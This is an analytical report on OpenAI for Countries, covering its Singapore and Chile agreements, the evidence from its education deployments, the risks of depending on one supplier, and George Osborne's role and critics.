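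In **Singapore**, OpenAI has promised the money. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information described its memorandum of understanding with the company as "a commitment of more than S$300 million by OpenAI". The agreement centres on an Applied AI Lab, OpenAI's first outside the United States, whose team is to grow to more than 200 roles "in the next few years". Many will be forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside a customer's own staff to build systems around OpenAI's models. OpenAI will also train mid-career software engineers for this work, give technology workers access to Codex, and advise start-ups and small businesses. The government contributes its own training schemes and a set of national priorities, including public services, finance and healthcare.

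Much of the S$300 million will probably pay for OpenAI's own engineers. Singapore will benefit from having skilled people work there on local problems, but the same engineers will also help OpenAI win business in a country that already uses ChatGPT heavily. The ministry gave no deadline for OpenAI to spend the money, and a memorandum of understanding is a weak form of agreement for such a large promise.

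Some of the education work had started by 20 May 2026, when OpenAI added Singapore to its schools program. OpenAI was running workshops for teachers and supporting tools that the education ministry and the government's technology agency had built, including one to help pupils learn their mother tongues.

**Chile**'s agreement commits both sides to the least. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum with OpenAI at a conference in California on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork, train civil servants to use it safely and offer start-ups technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set the goals and a first work plan. OpenAI said, "The MoU sets no investment or purchasing commitment."

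The American SI Exports Program, a US Commerce Department scheme that helps American AI companies win business abroad, supports the agreement. OpenAI is one of its "anchor partners". So even a small training agreement is part of American trade policy, much as the data-centre projects are. The risk for Chile is low, because it has committed no money and has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries. The drawback may come later, if civil servants trained on one company's tools ask for them when the ministry decides to buy.

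### Education for Countries and its research

Education for Countries, the schools part of the program, started at Davos with Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and the Italian university rectors. OpenAI offered them ChatGPT Edu, training and certificates, a network of other partners, and joint research on whether the tools help pupils learn (OpenAI, 2026). Teachers generally get access first, and secondary pupils usually start in small pilots. University students already have access. OpenAI planned to announce a second group of countries later in 2026.

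OpenAI (2026) said in May that deployments now "begin as research partnerships" and use its own Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. The largest study is in Estonia, where the University of Tartu and Stanford University are working with AI Leap and OpenAI to follow more than 20,000 students over time. OpenAI has committed to sharing the findings publicly.

Estonia gave schools across the country access from the start so that no pupil would miss out because of where they studied. This leaves the study's researchers without an obvious comparison group of similar pupils who lack the app. They can compare pupils who use it often with those who rarely do, but these pupils will also differ in motivation and ability. The study may still show how pupils use AI and which habits go with better results, but it will be harder to show that ChatGPT Edu caused any improvement.

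By November 2026 there were no published results on learning from the Estonian program, according to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary that checks an OpenAI report on education against its sources. What OpenAI had published in May, as "concrete signals of positive impact", was mostly figures for use and satisfaction:

- In Jordan, more than 1 million students and 100,000 teachers had "engaged" with an AI assistant called Siraj.
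- In Kazakhstan, 84,000 educators had completed training, and nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work. The 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about one a day each.
- In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in an early university survey reported higher productivity, and they put the saving at around five hours a week.

The Slovak estimate of time saved looks high next to Estonia's. In AI Leap's survey, 794 of 828 teachers used AI at work, but the 723 who estimated the time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. University lecturers and schoolteachers do different work, and both groups were guessing, but a ministry planning its staffing should still use the lower Estonian figure.

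Estonia's pupil app did worse, with 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction and a net promoter score of −27.5, which means that people who would discourage others from using it clearly outnumbered those who would recommend it. Only 182 people responded, so the score may not represent the 20,000 pupils with access, but it is still a poor start for an app meant to draw pupils away from the ordinary ChatGPT.

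OpenAI was more careful in its November report, introduced in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. According to Park, OpenAI wrote there that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advised governments to arrange independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. This is good advice, and most of the figures OpenAI presented in May do not meet that standard.

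Research from outside the program on whether AI helps students learn has had mixed results. *Friend or foe?* (2026), an evidence review by the European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, reports that in experiments, students who used generative AI to build on their own understanding tended to learn more, while those who accepted its output mechanically could learn less. In the OECD's international PISA tests, pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, warned that this does not show that chatbots caused the lower scores. Struggling pupils may use them more often.

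Teachers seem to have a large effect on how pupils use AI. In a spring 2026 survey of 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, the think tank ThinkYoung found that 79% had used AI for homework but only 47% had received guidance on how to do so. Among pupils without guidance from a teacher, 36% had AI do the assignment for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. The survey cannot prove that guidance caused the difference, but it fits the Commission's finding and supports OpenAI's policy of starting with teachers. None of this research compares ChatGPT Edu with another tool or a good textbook.

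### Dependence, data and price

The most thorough list of objections comes from the Estonian program itself. AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the program's risks, and the centre named twelve. Several concern dependence on a foreign supplier, which is also at issue in the dispute over sovereign AI. The supplier could raise its prices beyond what the state budget can easily cover, have a failure that disrupts teaching, or pass on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state.

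Estonia has responded by considering other suppliers too. The Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* mentioned negotiations with both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. AI Leap's timetable, *For Whom and When?*, included plans to test Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT in summer 2025. Most teachers in the spring 2026 survey used ChatGPT and a third also used Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026).

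These are useful precautions, but the pupils' app still runs on ChatGPT Edu. Engineers could probably move it to another model more easily than teachers could replace their lesson plans and habits. The Tartu centre also listed a domestic replacement as a risk, because it might be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service. Singapore's education ministry, which is trying tools from several companies, is in a stronger position to bargain.

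The centre also warned of a data breach, and of schools that lack the means or control to meet their legal duties to pupils. The second problem may be harder to solve, since some Estonian schools struggled even to set up accounts. OpenAI describes its education products as "secure, compliant, and private" and is working on age-appropriate behaviour for young users.

Greece has added government rules to its supplier's assurances, which gives parents rules they can enforce whichever company supplies the software. OpenAI says two ministries issued a joint decision in May 2026 that makes participation voluntary for schools and requires a privacy assessment before they begin. The decision also bans profiling of pupils and fully automated marking, and requires each participating school to appoint an AI coordinator.

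The objection about price has the weakest answer. The first Maltese subscriptions will run out in 2027, and it is unclear whether users, the government or OpenAI will pay after that. Osborne's reply is in effect that governments should expect to pay. He said of the Maltese agreement, "Intelligence is becoming a national utility", and OpenAI's announcement compared it to electricity. But regulators usually limit what customers pay for electricity, and none limits the price of ChatGPT. Maltese users can go back to the free version when their year ends, but a school system that has trained its teachers on ChatGPT Edu would find it much harder to refuse a higher price.

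## George Osborne as head of the program

George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, announced on 16 December 2025 that he was joining OpenAI as managing director and head of OpenAI for Countries. He called OpenAI "the most exciting and promising company in the world right now", according to The Independent's *OpenAI hires former UK Chancellor George Osborne to put AI into government*. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, announced the hire the same day. Osborne works from London and was due to start in January 2026, in time for OpenAI's event in Davos, Lamba reported for Reuters.

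OpenAI for Countries was already seven months old when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) described Osborne's job as leading "a new effort". Chris Lehane had presented the program at its launch, and Jason Kwon had promoted it in Asia. Osborne seems to be the first person whose main job is to run it.

Lehane wrote that Osborne would expand existing partnerships and build new ones. According to Ulea's *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI*, Lehane also said the program had worked with more than 50 countries and that 30 governments had expressed interest in joining. Most of that work must not have led to an agreement, since only eleven countries had joined by late January.

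It is unclear who Osborne reports to. Lehane is most likely, because he set out Osborne's duties and accompanied him to a meeting in Delhi in February 2026. If so, the program and the Asia-Pacific business are under different executives, since Kiran Mani, who runs the Asia-Pacific business, reports to Kwon.

Osborne left the investment bank Evercore to join OpenAI, but he still chairs the British Museum's trustees and the Global Advisory Council of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. London Tech Week's *George Osborne*, a speaker page from June 2026, lists both posts. His Coinbase role overlaps with his work for OpenAI. In December 2026, at the Gitex technology summit in Dubai, he predicted that cryptocurrencies would be important for payments made by AI agents. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported the prediction without mentioning Coinbase, which would profit if it came true. Officials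 who hear such predictions from Osborne should know that he has roles at both OpenAI and Coinbase.

### Access to leaders and the Canada talks

Finance ministries have a say in both kinds of agreement OpenAI makes. A data centre may need tax relief or cheaper electricity, and a school program needs money every year after the pilot ends. The minister who likes the project usually has to persuade the treasury to pay for it. Osborne spent six years judging such requests and should know which promised savings a treasury will believe. Lightcap's related reason for hiring him was that governments need help understanding how AI fits into their economic strategy and public services.

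The effect of this knowledge is hard to see in the published agreements, but Osborne's access to leaders is easier to observe. On 19 February 2026 he, Lehane and Pragya Misra of OpenAI's Indian office met India's vice president, C.P. Radhakrishnan, according to ANI's *Senior OpenAI officials meet Vice President CP Radhakrishnan* (2026). The vice presidency is a high but largely ceremonial office, so the meeting probably did more for OpenAI's standing in India than for its sales.

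Osborne has known Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, since at least 2012, when he recruited Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, to run the Bank of England. In September 2026 Carney hosted an investment summit in Toronto for about 100 of the world's largest investment firms, hoping to attract a trillion dollars over five years. Osborne said there that OpenAI was looking at data-centre partnerships in Canada because of the country's energy and land. He also called Carney's long-term plan "very impressive" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*).

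OpenAI was interested in Canada before Osborne took the job. In October 2025 Lehane met the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and praised its "strong AI talent, energy access, and capital", as Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Eyes Canadian Expansion, Meets with AI Minister* (2025) reported. OpenAI was then considering either building in Canada or becoming the first tenant of another developer's data centre, according to BetaKit's *“Stay tuned”: OpenAI teases Canadian office*. Eleven months later Osborne made much the same case and still said OpenAI was looking at partnerships. He brought a personal connection to the prime minister but had no agreement to announce.

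Canada's selection process may limit what that connection can achieve. On 15 January 2026 the federal government invited proposals for sovereign data centres of more than 100 megawatts. Selected applicants may sign a memorandum of understanding to explore government support. The call is open, so OpenAI's rivals can apply too. But the law firm Torys noted in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) that the government gave few details of how a memorandum would lead to support. Vague terms leave more to ministers' discretion, which benefits a company with a connection to the prime minister.

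OpenAI also has opponents in the Canadian debate. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) asked whether the C$2 billion Canada is spending on sovereign computing would create value at home or pass through to American technology companies. It said OpenAI appeared to be the company seeking a share most aggressively. It also accused OpenAI of hiding what it knew about the perpetrator of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, while it lobbied in Ottawa. Osborne's remarks about energy and land explain why OpenAI wants to be in Canada, but they do not answer either criticism.

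OpenAI paused Stargate UK about three months after Osborne started. As a former chancellor, he can get the British government to listen to OpenAI, but he cannot lower the country's electricity prices.

### His argument to governments

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Osborne argued that countries without a leading AI company of their own have two conflicting fears: missing out on AI, and losing sovereignty if they depend on foreign systems. He said that holding back is the greater danger, because countries that do so will end up weaker and poorer, and their workers may leave for places that have adopted AI.

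By June he was talking about how to carry this out. His session at SXSW London, a technology and arts festival, was to cover trusted infrastructure, regulation, training, public adoption and tools adapted to each country, according to the organisers' *From Policy to Practice* (2026). OpenAI for Countries offers similar things.

Osborne is right about the two fears. *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), an account of the Delhi summit by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that delegates could not agree on what sovereignty meant, but that many countries wanted control of their data and a choice of suppliers. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* also supports his assumption that most countries will not build a leading model themselves. It reports that many panellists recognised the scale required as a barrier and preferred to concentrate on particular national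 needs, such as AI in more languages.

The claim that hesitant countries will be poorer is plausible but much less certain. If AI makes workers more productive, countries that use it well should gain an advantage. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* says that countries that seize the opportunity "will be ahead competitively, economically, and socially", but its figures on ChatGPT use cannot prove this.

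In a Davos interview published by Hub Culture, Osborne discussed how Pakistan, Vietnam and Morocco were leading in AI adoption. All three are much poorer than many of the countries they are said to be overtaking. AI may help them catch up economically, but it is too early to tell.

The warning about workers leaving is mostly assertion. People in most countries can already use ChatGPT without an agreement between OpenAI and their government, so it is hard to see why they would leave because their government turned OpenAI down. Skilled people do move for better pay and prospects, and some programmers might care which tools an employer gives them, but neither depends on such an agreement.

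Accepting Osborne's argument also doesn't require a government to sign the agreements he is selling. A government could agree with everything he says about delay and still buy from several companies, or run open-source models on its own computers for some services. Mozilla argued in Delhi for the open-source route and reported a consensus that control by a few companies met nobody's definition of sovereignty. Mozilla is not neutral, since it has long promoted open-source software, but the option is real and eases both fears Osborne describes. His argument works best against the few governments that want to avoid AI altogether.

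### Critics, and the rules on political hires

Some critics see Osborne's appointment as a sign that AI companies are starting to behave like governments. The Spectator Australia's *Why Big Tech keeps hiring Britain’s former politicians* (2026) argued that the largest technology companies have moved into "something closer to state-building", because their systems increasingly replace public infrastructure. On this view, the companies hire former ministers less for their influence than to appear accountable. State-building describes OpenAI for Countries fairly well, since its head negotiates with governments about schools, public services and national infrastructure.

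Lehane has nearly accepted part of the criticism. In May 2026 he said that AI companies and government had become so dependent on each other that managing them might require a new public-private hybrid, according to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026).

At Gitex, Osborne replied that governments, not private companies, have the authority to make the rules. *Gitex 2026* (Cabral, 2026) summed this up as governments, "not Sam Altman", being in charge. Osborne pointed out that OpenAI and other leading developers were asking for legislation, which he called unusual for technology companies, and said OpenAI had held back models when it was not sure they were safe. He also expected Britain to make AI regulation a main theme of its G20 presidency in 2027. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) had reported the British plan in September.

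The reply is legally correct, but in practice most of the governments Osborne visits can regulate how people use ChatGPT on their territory and have little say over how OpenAI trains its models in the United States. A company that asks for legislation may still want it to be light, and Axios listed light regulation among the things AI companies need from government.

The reply also depends on which government is in charge. In the same session, Osborne described OpenAI's work with Abu Dhabi, which is putting AI agents into government systems, as the first and perhaps most comprehensive model for the program. Government control is a weaker safeguard there because citizens cannot vote out the people who exercise it.

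Other critics object that Osborne is selling his political contacts. Reader (2025) wrote in *From Brexit to Bots, George Osborne Returns to Run OpenAI’s UK Pitch* that Britain's political class "keeps cashing in" and expected Osborne to influence regulation and contracts in OpenAI's favour. A column in The Independent described the job as "chatting up the government" to use more AI. Osborne could fairly answer that nothing is hidden, because every official he meets can see from his title whom he works for. Much of his visible work has also been outside Britain, and Stargate UK is hardly evidence that he has won favours for OpenAI. But the charge is partly true, because OpenAI could have hired an experienced salesperson without a former chancellor's contacts and is presumably paying partly for those contacts.

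Osborne needed no clearance to join OpenAI under the British rules on jobs after government, because he left the government in 2016 and the rules covered him only until 2018. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* require former ministers to seek advice on any new job for two years after leaving office. An independent adviser can recommend that they wait or that they stay out of commercial dealings with their old department, and these conditions also end after two years, as the Institute for Government explains. Two other bodies took over the functions of the watchdog that gave this advice in October 2025, according to the government's page on *Business appointment rules*, but the change did not affect Osborne.

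A two-year limit makes sense for confidential information, which soon goes out of date, but it is much less effective for personal relationships. Osborne's connection with Carney was still useful at the Toronto summit, 14 years after it began.

Osborne's job is to persuade governments, which may set him apart from Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, who took advisory jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic while the rules still applied to him. The companies assured the watchdog that Sunak's work would be "internally focused" and separate from British policy. The Spectator Australia treats such restrictions as typical of hires like his and concludes that the companies are not mainly trying to persuade governments, which may be true in Sunak's case. Osborne's job also differs from that of Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, who joined Facebook in 2018 to run its global affairs and communications.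 Osborne is trying to win new business, whereas Clegg had to defend an established company's conduct.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 raised a more serious conflict of interest. Clifford had been the public face of Britain's sovereign AI strategy, and he still chaired ARIA, a public agency with £800 million for high-risk research, when he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) objected that he would have confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Clifford first offered to stay out of matters involving Anthropic. After a backlash, he said he would step down so that the new job did not become "a distraction", and insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. He planned to stay on as interim chair for six months, so Darling's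 objection still applies for that period.

Osborne's inside knowledge of the British government was nine years old when he joined OpenAI, so it was far less useful. His value lies in his contacts abroad, and with Clifford in an international post, Anthropic now also has a well-connected Briton to send to the same ministers.
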